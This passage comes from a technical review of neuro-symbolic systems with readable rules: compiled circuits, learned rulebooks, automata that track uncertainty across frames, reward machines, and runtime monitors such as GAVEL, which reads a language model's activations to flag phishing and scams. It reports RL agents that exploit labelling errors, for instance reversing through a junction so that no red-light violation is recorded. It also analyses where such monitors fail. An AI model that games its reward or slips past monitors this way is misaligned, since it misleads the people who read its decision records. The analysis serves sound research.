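Two concepts have four combinations, but the 112 bird attributes used by Koh and colleagues have about 5 × 10³³, too many for any computer to list. *Knowledge compilation* avoids listing them by rewriting the rule as a circuit in which the branches joined by an "or" can never both be true, and the branches joined by an "and" have no concept in common. Every "or" then becomes an addition and every "and" a multiplication.

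The stop rule becomes "pedestrian, or else no pedestrian and a red light". With a probability of 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.5 for a red light, the count is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The circuit for a similar rule with 112 concepts joined by "or" needs only a few hundred operations.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in a longer version of their DeepProbLog paper, work through a slightly bigger example. An alarm goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2), and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it (0.5). Mary calls in three of the eight combinations of burglary, earthquake and hearing, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.14. The circuit computes the same total in one pass, as 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1).

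The same circuit also computes the gradients needed for training. Each node holds a probability and its rate of change with respect to each input, and the ordinary rules for differentiating sums and products combine these on the way up. In the alarm example, the probability that Mary calls rises by 0.45 for each unit of earthquake probability and by 0.4 for each unit of burglary probability. When a neural network supplies the inputs, standard backpropagation uses these rates to train it. For the stop rule, the rates are 0.5 for the pedestrian and 0.4 for the red light. Both rates are positive, so training on an image labelled "stop" raises both scores, whichever of the two the image shows.

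DeepProbLog can also use concepts with more than two possible values. A handwritten digit has exactly one of ten values, so the network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, and the system treats only separate images as independent. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the first image shows a 0 and the second shows a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1, and the second a probability of 0.2 of being 0 and 0.6 of being 1. Only two pairs of digits add up to 1, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. The system drops digits above 1 before it builds the circuit, because they can't be part of that sum.

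Compilation doesn't always succeed. Exact counting is intractable in the worst case, and for some rules every known circuit is enormous. The designer has to compile a fixed rule only once, and each new image then needs a single pass through the circuit. The method also extends to rules over time, where an automaton carries a probability for each of its states from one video frame to the next.

### Rules that run and rules that only train

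DeepProbLog uses the count both in training and when making decisions, so a decision that contradicts the rule has a probability of exactly zero. The Semantic Loss uses the same count only in training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced it to help models learn more from unlabelled data, for example by penalising a digit classifier unless its output points to exactly one digit. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. For an image labelled "stop" and a count of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22, which is also the loss that DeepProbLog would minimise.

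Marconato and colleagues report that the two methods have the same effect on the concept classifier if training reaches its optimum, which it rarely does in practice. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares the Semantic Loss with a semantic probabilistic layer, which builds the formula into the network's output so that every prediction satisfies it. Under the Semantic Loss, consistency with the rules (1 means that predictions always obey them) was only 0.21 to 0.22 on one hard logic task and 0.23 to 0.42 on sudoku. The loss still raised the F1 score on sudoku by 0.11 to 0.15.

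Per-label accuracy can make a network trained this way look better than it is. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) notes that rival methods sometimes get more individual labels right while producing a combination of labels that the rules forbid. For a car, that could mean a pedestrian score of 0.9 together with the decision "go". Citing the rule would not explain that decision, because the network did not apply the rule when making it. A penalty does let the designer discard the circuit after training, which saves memory and time.

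Logic Tensor Networks fall between the two. Training penalizes the network for violating a fuzzy version of the rule. At inference, the system takes the most probable list of concept values and picks the decision that best satisfies the rule. The oddities of fuzzy logic can distort what the network learns, but they have much less influence on how the rule applies to hard concept values.

### Rules learned from data

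All of these methods assume that someone has written the rule. When nobody knows the rule, the system must also learn how to get from concepts to a decision, and the usual linear layer is sometimes too simple for this. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) tested a linear layer on digit addition, and it got 0 percent of sums right. Nine different pairs of digits add up to 8, and no set of weights on the single digits picks out exactly those nine. A small neural network in its place scored 97 percent, but people can't read how it reaches its answers. Several designs try to learn something as readable as a rule and as flexible as a network. They differ considerably in how much a person can inspect before the system is used.

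The *Deep Concept Reasoner* offers the least to inspect in advance, because it generates a new rule for every input. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives each concept an ordinary score and an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the concept appears in that input. One small network uses the embedding to determine whether the concept should appear in the rule as is or negated. Another determines whether it should appear at all. For a picture of a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" left out as irrelevant. The system then uses fuzzy logic to evaluate the rule on the concept scores.

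The Deep Concept Reasoner reached 97.4 percent accuracy on digit addition without being given the rules of arithmetic. Four systems that were given the correct rules, including DeepProbLog, scored between 97.2 and 98.0 percent. So on this simple task, writing the rule by hand improved accuracy little or not at all, but it lets users know the rule in advance. Users of the Deep Concept Reasoner can read each rule after the decision, or collect the rules from the training data, round them to true or false and join them into one long formula. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that this formula may not match the model's exact reasoning. A new image could also produce a rule that nobody has seen.

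Their earlier *entropy-based* networks do provide a formula before deployment, but the formula doesn't make the decisions. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), an ordinary network maps concepts to answers, and a penalty during training pushes it to rely on only a few concepts. After training, the method rounds the concepts and outputs to true or false and records which combinations of concepts led to "yes". It joins the concepts in each combination with "and", joins the combinations with "or", and simplifies the resulting formula, so that "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" becomes "nose". The unsimplified formula has the same form as the rule that came out at 0.51 in product logic, but simplifying it here doesn't change its value because the concepts are already true or false.

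How far a reader can trust the formula depends on how often it agrees with the network. They agreed on 99.86 percent of new bird photographs and 79.11 percent of records of intensive-care patients, where the task was to predict recovery or death. The formulas were also unstable. When the researchers trained each network five times on different parts of the data, the same concepts reappeared in the formulas 36 percent of the time for the birds and 29 percent for intensive care, so a doctor who had studied one formula might find quite different concepts in the next.

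*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) puts the logic inside the model, pairing concepts and passing each pair through fuzzy versions of 16 logic gates, such as "and", "implies" and "exactly one of". The model learns a weight for each gate, keeps the strongest weighted output for each pair, and scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of those outputs. Accuracy on the bird photographs was 81.13 percent, compared with 75.20 percent for a standard bottleneck model. One learned condition for the grasshopper sparrow is that its main colour is grey or its belly is olive, but not both.

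All the pairs and weights can be inspected before deployment, and the decision depends only on the concepts. But the model doesn't give the reader a rule like the stop rule. It computes the answer from a weighted sum, so many conditions together can outweigh one, and it keeps only the strongest output, so the gate that determines the result can differ between inputs. Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, which suggests that the gates mainly make the model more flexible and that each one doesn't necessarily capture a fact about birds. On artificial images made according to known rules, however, the model recovered the three rules listed with no errors.

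The *Concept-based Memory Reasoner* of Debot and colleagues comes closest to a written rulebook. It learns a fixed set of rules, each of which marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, which the system applies to the concepts. People can read the whole set before deployment and prove properties of it. For example, if every rule that leads to "go" requires that no pedestrian be present, the car will never go when the classifier predicts a pedestrian, whichever rule the network selects. On photographs of celebrities, Debot and colleagues verified in this way that the model would never predict wavy hair for someone it had classified as bald.

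The selector, however, works from the raw image. The researchers prove that three rules are enough to let it produce any answer, whatever the concepts are: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. The model is therefore not a concept bottleneck as defined here.

The effect appears in the celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify wavy hair, black hair and sex from other facial attributes that don't contain enough information to do so reliably. Standard bottleneck models got all three right for 49 to 50 percent of photographs, an end-to-end network for 65.33 percent and the Memory Reasoner for 63.17 percent. Since even a powerful classifier working from the same concepts stayed near 50 percent, most of the extra accuracy must have come through the selector. Training favours rules that resemble the concepts actually present, which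 makes a meaningless rulebook less likely but still possible.

The Memory Reasoner also accepts hand-written rules. In one experiment on digit addition, Debot and colleagues made the rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules, and the model learned wrong ones. They added some correct rules by hand halfway through training. The model began to select them where they applied, and its own rules eventually became correct too. A person could write the entire rulebook, but as long as the selector remains, no one can tell from the rules alone which will apply to a given image.

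## Automata: rules over sequences, and errors that persist

The rules so far take the concepts in one input and return one decision, but many useful rules are about the order of events. For example, a car should slow down after its driver becomes tired, and a robot should fetch the coffee before it goes to the office. To apply such a rule to video, a system has to store information about earlier frames, which an automaton does by moving between a fixed set of states. The decision record lists those states, so a reader can see what the system stored. But a concept error in one frame can put the automaton in the wrong state, which then affects later decisions.

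### A rule with memory

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) explains its system with a rule about driving: if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car should not be going fast at the next step. For each image, a concept classifier estimates the concepts tired, blocked and fast. The automaton needs three states, which can be called "clear", "warned" and "violation".

| Current state | Condition in the new image | Next state |
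|---|---|---|
| Clear | Neither tired nor blocked | Clear |
| Clear | Tired or blocked | Warned |
| Warned | Not fast, and neither tired nor blocked | Clear |
| Warned | Not fast, and tired or blocked | Warned |
| Warned | Fast | Violation |
| Violation | Anything | Violation |

The automaton starts in "clear", and a sequence obeys the rule if the automaton ends in "clear" or "warned". No transition leads out of "violation", which makes it an *absorbing* state. This fits the rule because slowing down later doesn't undo a violation.

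A *symbolic automaton* consists of a set of concepts V, a set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a function δ that assigns each pair of states a logical formula over the concepts, and a set F of accepting states. It is *deterministic* if each state has exactly one true outgoing formula for every combination of concept values. For example, the three conditions for leaving or staying in "warned" cover all eight combinations of the three concepts and never overlap. Anyone who knows the current state and the concept values can therefore work out the next state.

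A classical automaton has a separate transition for each combination of concept values. "Tired or blocked" is true in six of the eight combinations, so the symbolic version replaces six transitions with one. Every added concept doubles the number of combinations, so the saving grows quickly. Having fewer transitions also makes the automaton much easier to read.

Even so, Manginas and colleagues describe automata as cumbersome to define by hand. A designer can instead write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and have a program translate it into an automaton. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, but is often quite small in practice. When it is small, a reader can check both the formula and the automaton.

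### Carrying uncertainty from frame to frame

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for tired, 0.3 for blocked and 0.6 for fast on the first image, then 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, the driver counts as tired in the first image, so the automaton moves to "warned". The car also counts as fast, but speed only matters after a warning. In the second image the car doesn't count as fast, so there is no violation. The decision record shows a single path, from "clear" to "warned" and then "warned" again, but doesn't show that the outcome depended on a fast score of 0.3.

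NeSyA keeps that uncertainty by maintaining a *state belief*, a probability distribution over the states the automaton may be in. For each new image, it calculates the probability of every transition by weighted model counting. The new belief in a state q is then

α_new(q) = Σ α_old(q′) × P(the formula from q′ to q is true)

where the sum runs over all states q′. The transition probabilities form a matrix for each image:

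| Image | Current state | To clear | To warned | To violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clear | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| First | Warned | 0.056 | 0.344 | 0.6 |
| First | Violation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Clear | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Second | Warned | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.3 |
| Second | Violation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.86 in the first row is the probability that the driver is tired or the road is blocked, which is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7. Each row sums to 1 because the automaton is deterministic, so exactly one transition must happen.

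The belief starts at [1, 0, 0] because the automaton is certainly in "clear". After the first image it is [0.14, 0.86, 0]. After the second, the belief in "warned" is 0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.720, and the belief in "violation" is 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258. The full belief is about [0.022, 0.720, 0.258]. (The paper prints the first number as 0.023.) The probability that the sequence obeys the rule is the sum of the beliefs in the two accepting states, about 0.742. The system therefore reports a 26 percent chance of a violation, where thresholding reported none.

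Manginas and colleagues prove that this step-by-step update gives exactly the same result as listing every possible sequence of concept values and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to each state. With three concepts, there are 64 sequences for two images and about 10²⁷ for thirty, whereas the update needs only one small matrix multiplication per image.

Weighted model counting already assumes that the concepts within an image are independent. The state belief also assumes that the uncertainty in one image is independent of the uncertainty in the next. If the second image's scores kept repeating, the probability of a violation would rise from 0.26 to 0.47 and then 0.63, although the fast score never went above 0.3. This is correct if each image has a separate 30 percent chance of showing the car going fast, but much too high if the classifier is unsure each time for the same reason,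 such as a blurred speedometer.

A fuzzy version of the automaton also combines alternative paths to a state incorrectly. The automaton can reach "warned" after the second image through "clear" or through "warned", but not both. Model counting therefore adds the two probabilities, which gives 0.720. Product logic's formula for "or" also subtracts their product, as if the paths could overlap, and gives 0.640. The values for the three states then add up to only 0.92, and the shortfall grows as the sequence gets longer.

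### Tests on emoji and surveillance video

Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with an existing fuzzy system on artificial driving sequences. Each image showed one of two emojis for each concept, one meaning true and the other false, with random noise added. Training used labels only for whole sequences, so the network had to learn the concepts from whether each sequence obeyed the rule. They tested three automata of increasing size, with 100 sequences that obeyed the rule and 100 that broke it. Each cell in the table gives NeSyA's accuracy first, then the fuzzy system's.

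| Automaton | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 concepts | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| 4 states, 4 concepts | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.55 |
| 6 states, 5 concepts | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.50 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so on the two larger automata the fuzzy system had learned almost nothing from sequences of 30 images. Its results on the smallest automaton don't follow a clear trend, and its accuracy at 20 images varied widely between runs. The overlap problem in product logic may explain some of the gap, though the experiment doesn't isolate a cause. The figures measure only the decision about the whole sequence, not how often the individual concepts were right.

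NeSyA's other main advantage was speed. On the hardest task, it took 0.08 seconds to process one batch of training sequences, while DeepStochLog, an earlier probabilistic system that gives the same answers, took about 30 seconds. DeepProbLog, which is not designed for sequences, took 140 seconds for a single sequence of 15 images on the easiest task.

A second test used CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos in which actors walk around and meet. For each pair of people, the system had to label each frame as "meeting", "moving" or "no event". A network estimated whether each person was walking, running, active or inactive, and a separate calculation determined whether the two were close together. A three-state automaton then produced the labels. NeSyA reached an F1 score of 0.85 on new videos, compared with 0.78 for a Transformer with about ten times as many parameters and 0.56 for an LSTM,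 an older kind of network for sequences.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used only eight training videos and three test videos, and NeSyA's score had a standard deviation of 0.20 across ten runs. Each method's score is also its best from three learning rates, with no separate data for choosing the rate. More importantly, the correct labels came from running the automaton on the true activities. Human annotators had also labelled the events, but their start and end times differed from the automaton's. The test therefore assumes that the rule is perfect and measures how well each method reproduces it.

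DeepDFA, by Umili and colleagues, is also probabilistic but uses a simple automaton, in which exactly one symbol is true at each step. Such an automaton generally needs a symbol for every combination of concept values. The nine CAVIAR concepts have 512 combinations, but many are impossible because a person can't walk and run at the same time, for example. With four activities for each person and two values for closeness, 32 symbols are enough. This also removes part of the independence problem. A classifier that scores all nine concepts separately gives some probability to impossible combinations, which DeepDFA excludes.

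On CAVIAR, DeepDFA matched NeSyA's best score of 0.85, with a smaller standard deviation (0.11). At the other two learning rates, it scored 0.53 and 0.73, against NeSyA's 0.60 and 0.81. DeepDFA did slightly better than NeSyA in another experiment, where the systems learned to recognise images of zeros and ones from rules about their order, then classified sequences two or three times longer than those in training.

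The change makes the automaton harder to read. The symbolic version might label a transition "both walking and close together". DeepDFA labels transitions with numbers from 0 to 31, so the reader needs a list to find out that 0 means two inactive people who are not close together.

### How a small error rate adds up

A false detection of a red light spoils one decision in a single-image system, but it can spoil every later decision in an automaton with an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Suppose a concept triggers a permanent "violation" state and the classifier falsely detects that concept in 1 percent of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through 100 frames (just over three seconds at 30 frames a second) without a false violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. The other 63 percent of the time, the automaton ends in "violation" although nothing happened.

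Per-concept accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how an automaton will perform. Even a classifier that is 99 percent accurate would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 frames to keep the chance of a false violation below 1 percent over 100 frames. Longer videos would require an even lower rate.

The effect of an error depends on the automaton as well as the classifier. In the driving example, a false detection of tiredness moves the automaton to "warned", but it returns to "clear" after one step if the car isn't going fast in the next image and the concepts are correct again. The effect of a missed event can last as long as that of a false detection. If an automaton stays in a waiting state until a package arrives, and the classifier misses the only frame showing the arrival, the automaton remains in that state.

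Real errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused a mistake in one frame, such as a reflection on the windscreen, is usually still there in the next. The table compares three ways a classifier could be wrong in 1 percent of frames overall. It also shows what happens if the designer changes the rule so that a violation requires three detections in a row.

| How the false alarms occur | False violation within 100 frames | With three detections in a row required |
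|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 63% | About 0.01% |
| In blocks of ten frames | About 10% | About 10% |
| Throughout 1 in 100 videos | 1% | 1% |

For the same overall error rate, correlated errors cause fewer false violations because they fall in fewer places, but they are much harder to filter out. Requiring three consecutive detections almost eliminates independent errors but does nothing about errors that last ten frames. A designer who tested the filter on randomly flipped labels would therefore badly overestimate how well it works. The filter also adds states to the automaton, delays every real alarm by two frames and misses violations that last only one or two frames.

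Correlation has the opposite effect on missed events. If a red light stays on for 30 frames and the classifier has an independent 10 percent chance of missing it in each frame, it will almost certainly detect the light at least once. If a truck blocks the view, the classifier may miss the light in all 30.

### Agents that learn to exploit the errors

The problem gets worse when a learning system can influence which errors occur. A *reward machine* is an automaton that gives rewards to an agent learning by trial and error. Each transition has a logical formula and a number, and the agent receives that number as a reward when the formula is true. The concept classifier, which this literature calls a labelling function, determines which transitions happen. The agent uses the automaton's state as a record of what it has already done.

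In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when that classifier is unreliable. In one of their tasks, a robot on a grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It receives a reward of 1 for delivering gold, loses 0.05 for every move, and fails if it reaches the depot without gold. It can't observe whether it has found gold, so it relies on a classifier's estimate of the probability that each square contains gold.

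Thresholding worked well while errors were small, but it failed whenever the error for any square crossed the cut-off, because the automaton then recorded gold where there was none. The researchers also tried *independent belief updating*, which maintains a state belief as NeSyA does. It performed poorly overall, and the agents usually learned to dig repeatedly in the same square. If the classifier gives a worthless square a 30 percent chance of containing gold, five digs raise the belief that the robot has gold to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But either every dig in a square produces gold or none does, so the last four digs should not raise the belief. A version of the update that accounted for this was much more robust.

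Better concept scores would not necessarily solve the problem. In another task, a robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores, including washing the dishes, are done. Each has a one in three chance of being done already. Until the robot enters the kitchen, the best possible classifier gives each chore a probability of 1/3 at every step. Independent updating treats each step as a new chance that the dishes have been washed, so after t steps the belief that they have been washed is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps outside the kitchen, that belief is 98 percent, even though every score was perfectly calibrated and the robot has not seen or washed any dishes.

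Thresholding failed in a different way on a task with a traffic light. The agent had to drive through a junction, collect a package and drive back without crossing on red, but it could see only what was in front of it, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed through the junction. The light was green more often than red, so the most likely value of "crossed on red" was false, and thresholding recorded no violation. This gave the agent an incentive to reverse through the junction instead of waiting for green, and a person reading the decision record would not see any violations.

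Thresholding failed completely on the traffic light task but made progress on the kitchen task, while independent updating had the opposite results. Li and colleagues then trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict the automaton's state directly from everything the agent had observed and done. Agents that used its predictions learned about as well as agents that knew the true state.

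The recurrent network solves the correlation problem but bypasses the concepts. A reader can see that the system predicts the dishes are done, though not which concept values led to that prediction. Training the network also requires the automaton's true states, which are unavailable in many applications.

### State beliefs with known error rates

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, instead keep the concepts. They assume each concept has its own sensor with a known *sensitivity*, the chance of detecting the concept when it is present, and a known *specificity*, the chance of reporting nothing when it is absent. Bayes' rule combines these rates with how common the concept is to give the probability that a detection is correct. The state belief then uses that probability.

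The correction can be large. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), an extended study by largely the same team, describes a robot moving around an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99 percent. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that a coffee machine is there is only 65 percent, because the many squares without coffee produce about half as many false detections as the two coffee squares produce true ones. A thresholded automaton would record that the robot had reached the coffee machine.

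In the 2024 experiments, the system also had to learn the automaton from its noisy observations, which made them harder than a test of this idea needed to be. With one unreliable sensor, the agents still performed about as well as agents with a correct handwritten automaton, except on the noisiest versions of the two harder tasks. When all the sensors were unreliable, the method worked dependably only if a detection was correct at least about 75 percent of the time.

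Parać and colleagues also found that thresholding either worked or failed entirely. In their setting, every detection of a concept has the same probability of being correct, 0.8 in this test. The agents did well with a threshold of 0.7, which accepted all detections, but learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9, which rejected them all. A designer needs to know the error rates to choose a good threshold, and can use them to calculate a state belief instead.

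Both studies use independent updating, whose main weakness is that it mishandles repeated readings of the same square. In the office example, if the robot stays in place and the sensor reports coffee two more times, the belief that it has reached the coffee machine rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues point out that the robot has learned nothing new. If something fixed in that square fools the sensor, the belief should stay at 0.65. If the sensor's errors are random each time, three detections should raise it to more than 0.999. The update gives 0.96 in both cases because it treats the presence of a coffee machine as something that changes at random between readings.

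They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. That seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, but in these tasks the agents had less to gain from repeating an action than the robot that could dig for gold repeatedly in the same place. The result probably doesn't extend to tasks where an agent can repeat an action with little penalty and choose when to stop.

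Error accumulation did cause trouble in one of their tests, where the robot had to get coffee and then go to the office. An episode ended once the belief in a final state reached 50 percent. With all the sensors unreliable, a little probability moved to the "task completed" state at every step, so episodes could end before the robot had done anything. Agents with a learned automaton did better than agents with the correct handwritten one, because the probability accumulated more slowly in the learned version. A correct rule can therefore be a poor choice for an unreliable classifier. A designer might improve performance by changing the rule to compensate, but the rule would then no longer show readers the intended task.

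Longer tasks were also harder. When detections were 80 percent reliable, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did less well with four and mostly failed with five. The researchers explain that the automaton becomes difficult to learn because the chance of an error-free example falls exponentially with the number of locations. In another test, they replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, whose average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across concepts. Agents then performed below the optimum with both the learned automaton and the correct handwritten one. This is probably the most realistic test, and it suggests that a correct rule and a state belief are not enough when some of the classifiers are weak.

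Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, apply error rates to concepts from a vision-language model. A language model first writes the automaton from a description of the task, and the vision-language model then determines which concepts are true in each image. Comparing some of its labels with correct ones gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each concept. For every pair of states u and u′ and every observed label L̃, the system calculates

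C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ P(L | u) × P(L̃ | L)

where the sum runs over the true labels L that would move the automaton from u to u′. P(L | u) is how likely those labels are in the current state, and P(L̃ | L) is how likely the model is to output L̃ when L is true. The system multiplies these values by the old belief, adds them up for each new state and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

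This makes a single false alarm much less damaging. Suppose real violations begin in 1 of every 1,000 frames, and the classifier detects 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other frames. After one alarm, the relative weights are 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 for a real violation and 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 for a false alarm. The belief in "violation" is therefore about 9 percent, whereas a thresholded automaton would treat the violation as certain.

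RM-VLM also uses knowledge about which events are possible. If a robot must unlock a drawer before opening it, the automaton includes the unlocking step, so a false detection of an open drawer can't complete the task while the drawer is locked. The probabilities P(L | u) can also encode links between concepts, such as the rule that any object with a shape must have a colour. Parac, Ardon and colleagues report that RM-VLM had higher success rates than other reward methods based on vision-language models in all three test environments.

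The update still treats the classifier's errors in successive images as independent given the true labels. This assumption is doubtful for vision-language models, whose labelling errors tend to be systematic. If a reflection caused five false alarms in a row in the example above, the belief in a violation would rise from 9 to 37 percent.

### Monitoring a system with unreliable concepts

The same automata can also check a system that someone else has built. A *runtime monitor* checks a running system and reports whether it has broken a rule. A monitor that relies on a concept classifier has all the problems described above, but a person usually has to act on its reports, so the contents of the decision record are especially important.

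A monitor with hard concepts produces the clearest record. It gives one path through the automaton and identifies the frame and concept that caused the violation, so a person can check whether the concept was present in that frame. This works well if alarms are rare, but not at a false alarm rate of 1 percent per frame, because the monitor would soon report a violation in most videos.

A monitor that takes error rates into account can report probabilities instead, but someone has to choose the probability at which it raises an alarm. With the figures above and a threshold of 5 percent, a single detection would raise an alarm, and about 91 percent of those alarms would be false. A threshold of 50 percent would require eight separate detections, so the monitor would miss most real violations. No threshold avoids both problems, because a single detection from this classifier doesn't provide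 enough information to distinguish a real violation from a false detection. The monitor should report such cases as undecided, and a person would then have to review the video.

Probabilities also make the record harder to follow, because the automaton no longer takes a single path and a violation can become likely without clearly happening in any one frame. For an absorbing state, the record can still list how much probability each frame added. In the driving example with repeated scores, the four images add 0, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.15. A reader can see that the fast score of 0.3 accounts for all the probability added after the first image, and can check whether the last three images provide separate evidence.

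The reader must also trust the error rates, which are measured on labelled examples and may not hold in new conditions. Koh and colleagues found that concept error roughly doubled when they put the birds in their images against unfamiliar backgrounds. If the false alarm rate in the monitoring example doubled to 2 percent, the probability of a real violation after one alarm would fall from about 9 percent to less than 5 percent. The monitor would still report 9 percent until someone measured the rates again.

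Embedding Temporal Logic avoids unreliable named concepts by having temporal rules refer instead to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. For example, a rule could require that the embedding of a car's camera view never come too close to the embeddings of a set of reference images of blocked roads. This is attractive when a condition is easy to recognise but hard to define, or when there are too few labels to train a classifier for it. The system also never has to label an ambiguous image "blocked" or "not blocked".

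However, the record no longer includes a reason in words. It can show that the current image was close to a reference image, and a person can compare the two, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the obstacle, the weather or the colour of the road. The system can still be wrong, but it has no named concept whose accuracy people could measure or whose value they could correct. For a rule about red lights or speeding, where people already agree on what the words mean, a named concept with a measured error rate gives the reader more to check.

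## The argument that such systems are transparent, premise by premise

Designers who choose named concepts and written rules usually expect four benefits. A person can read why the system made a decision. Someone can check the rules before deployment. When a decision is wrong, an engineer can tell whether perception or the rules caused the error. And an organisation can change its policy by editing a rule, without retraining a network.

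The rule layer on its own does offer all of this, and the stop rule is short enough to check completely. But a decision record that reads "red light, so stop" shows only which rule fired, not whether there was a red light. In one of the invented driving images, the classifier mistook a pedestrian for a red light. Stopping was correct, but the reason in the record would be false.

### Five premises

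To get from readable rules to a transparent system, the argument needs five premises:

1. The rules are correct, complete and readable.
2. The concept values are right on this input, or the reader can tell when they are not.
3. The decision uses nothing but what the concepts name.
4. Each concept means what its name says.
5. A reader can act on the record.

If a concept value is wrong (premise 2), the rules produce a false explanation that is as readable as a true one. Leakage, such as a "red light" score that responds to brake lights, breaks premise 3. Reasoning shortcuts break premise 4, because the classifier can swap two concepts and still reach the right decisions. Premise 5 concerns people, who may overlook an error in the record or make the decision worse by correcting it.

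Some of the benefits need fewer premises than others. An engineer needs only the rules and a genuine bottleneck to prove that the car never drives on when the classifier reports a pedestrian. Showing that it never drives on when a pedestrian is actually there also requires an accurate classifier.

Recent systems suggest that premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. It looks the safest of the five because people can read the rules and fix any errors in them.

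### A monitor for conversations

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply the design to a language model's conversations. Their monitor looks for misuse such as phishing or automated scams. Instead of classifying the text, it uses the model's activations, the internal values that the network computes for each token (a word or part of a word). From these, a small recurrent network estimates which of 23 concepts are present. Some concepts are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "send", while others describe the topic or what the model is doing. Rules then combine them. Six of the nine are:

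| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threaten and taxation |
| Election propaganda | Create content and electoral politics |
| Racist content | Create content and ethnoracial identity and (threaten or hate speech) |
| Phishing | Create content and (click or provide or personal information) |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | SQL query crafting and incorrect SQL syntax |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information and payment tools and any of seven instructions to the user |

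To train the concept classifier, the researchers used 300 short texts per concept, written by GPT-4.1. They told the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded its activations.

The average AUC across the nine kinds of misuse was 0.99, so a conversation with misuse almost always scored higher than a harmless one on a related subject. GPT-4.1 also wrote these test conversations, so results on ordinary dialogue are probably a better guide to everyday use. There the monitor raised false alarms in 8.8 percent of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of exchanges with an AI assistant, and in 0.8 percent from DialogSum, a collection of everyday conversations. Four of the nine rules include "create content", which people often ask an assistant to do, and this may explain much of the difference.

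As with any monitor for rare events, most alarms would be false. If 1 in 1,000 conversations involved misuse and the monitor caught 94 percent of those (its average in one test), about 99 in 100 alarms would be false at the UltraChat false-alarm rate, and about 9 in 10 at the DialogSum rate. An auditor would therefore spend most of the time dismissing false alarms, and a readable record could make that much faster.

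The rules did improve precision on hard cases. GAVEL wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on related subjects, while a classifier that Rozenfeld and colleagues trained directly on examples of each kind of misuse flagged 7 percent. On UltraChat, the direct classifier wrongly flagged 3 percent of conversations, and GAVEL flagged more.

### What the auditor sees

When a rule fires, the auditor can see the rule and the words that triggered each concept. In an example from a simulated tax scam, the display colours the words by concept: "build trust", "taxation" and "personal information". Anyone can check at a glance whether the coloured words are about tax. A bare "scam" label would give the auditor much less to check.

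However, only one of those three concepts, taxation, appears in the tax scam rule. The rule also requires a threat, which the auditor would have to look for elsewhere in the conversation. The colours also show where the classifier detected a concept but not why. Because the classifier uses activations, it may mark "threaten" on a sentence that contains no threat. The auditor then can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or detected something that the model was processing but didn't write.

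A concept's name can also mislead readers. Rozenfeld and colleagues define "build trust" as attempts to build *false* credibility or rapport, but someone who knows only the name would expect the concept to appear in any reassuring conversation.

Even a short rule can be hard to write down consistently. The paper gives the phishing rule as a readable version and as a formula. The readable version includes telling the user to "grant" access, but the formula uses the concept for "provide" instead. The two versions would give different results for a message that asks for remote access to a computer but contains no link and no request for information.

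### Does the election rule define propaganda?

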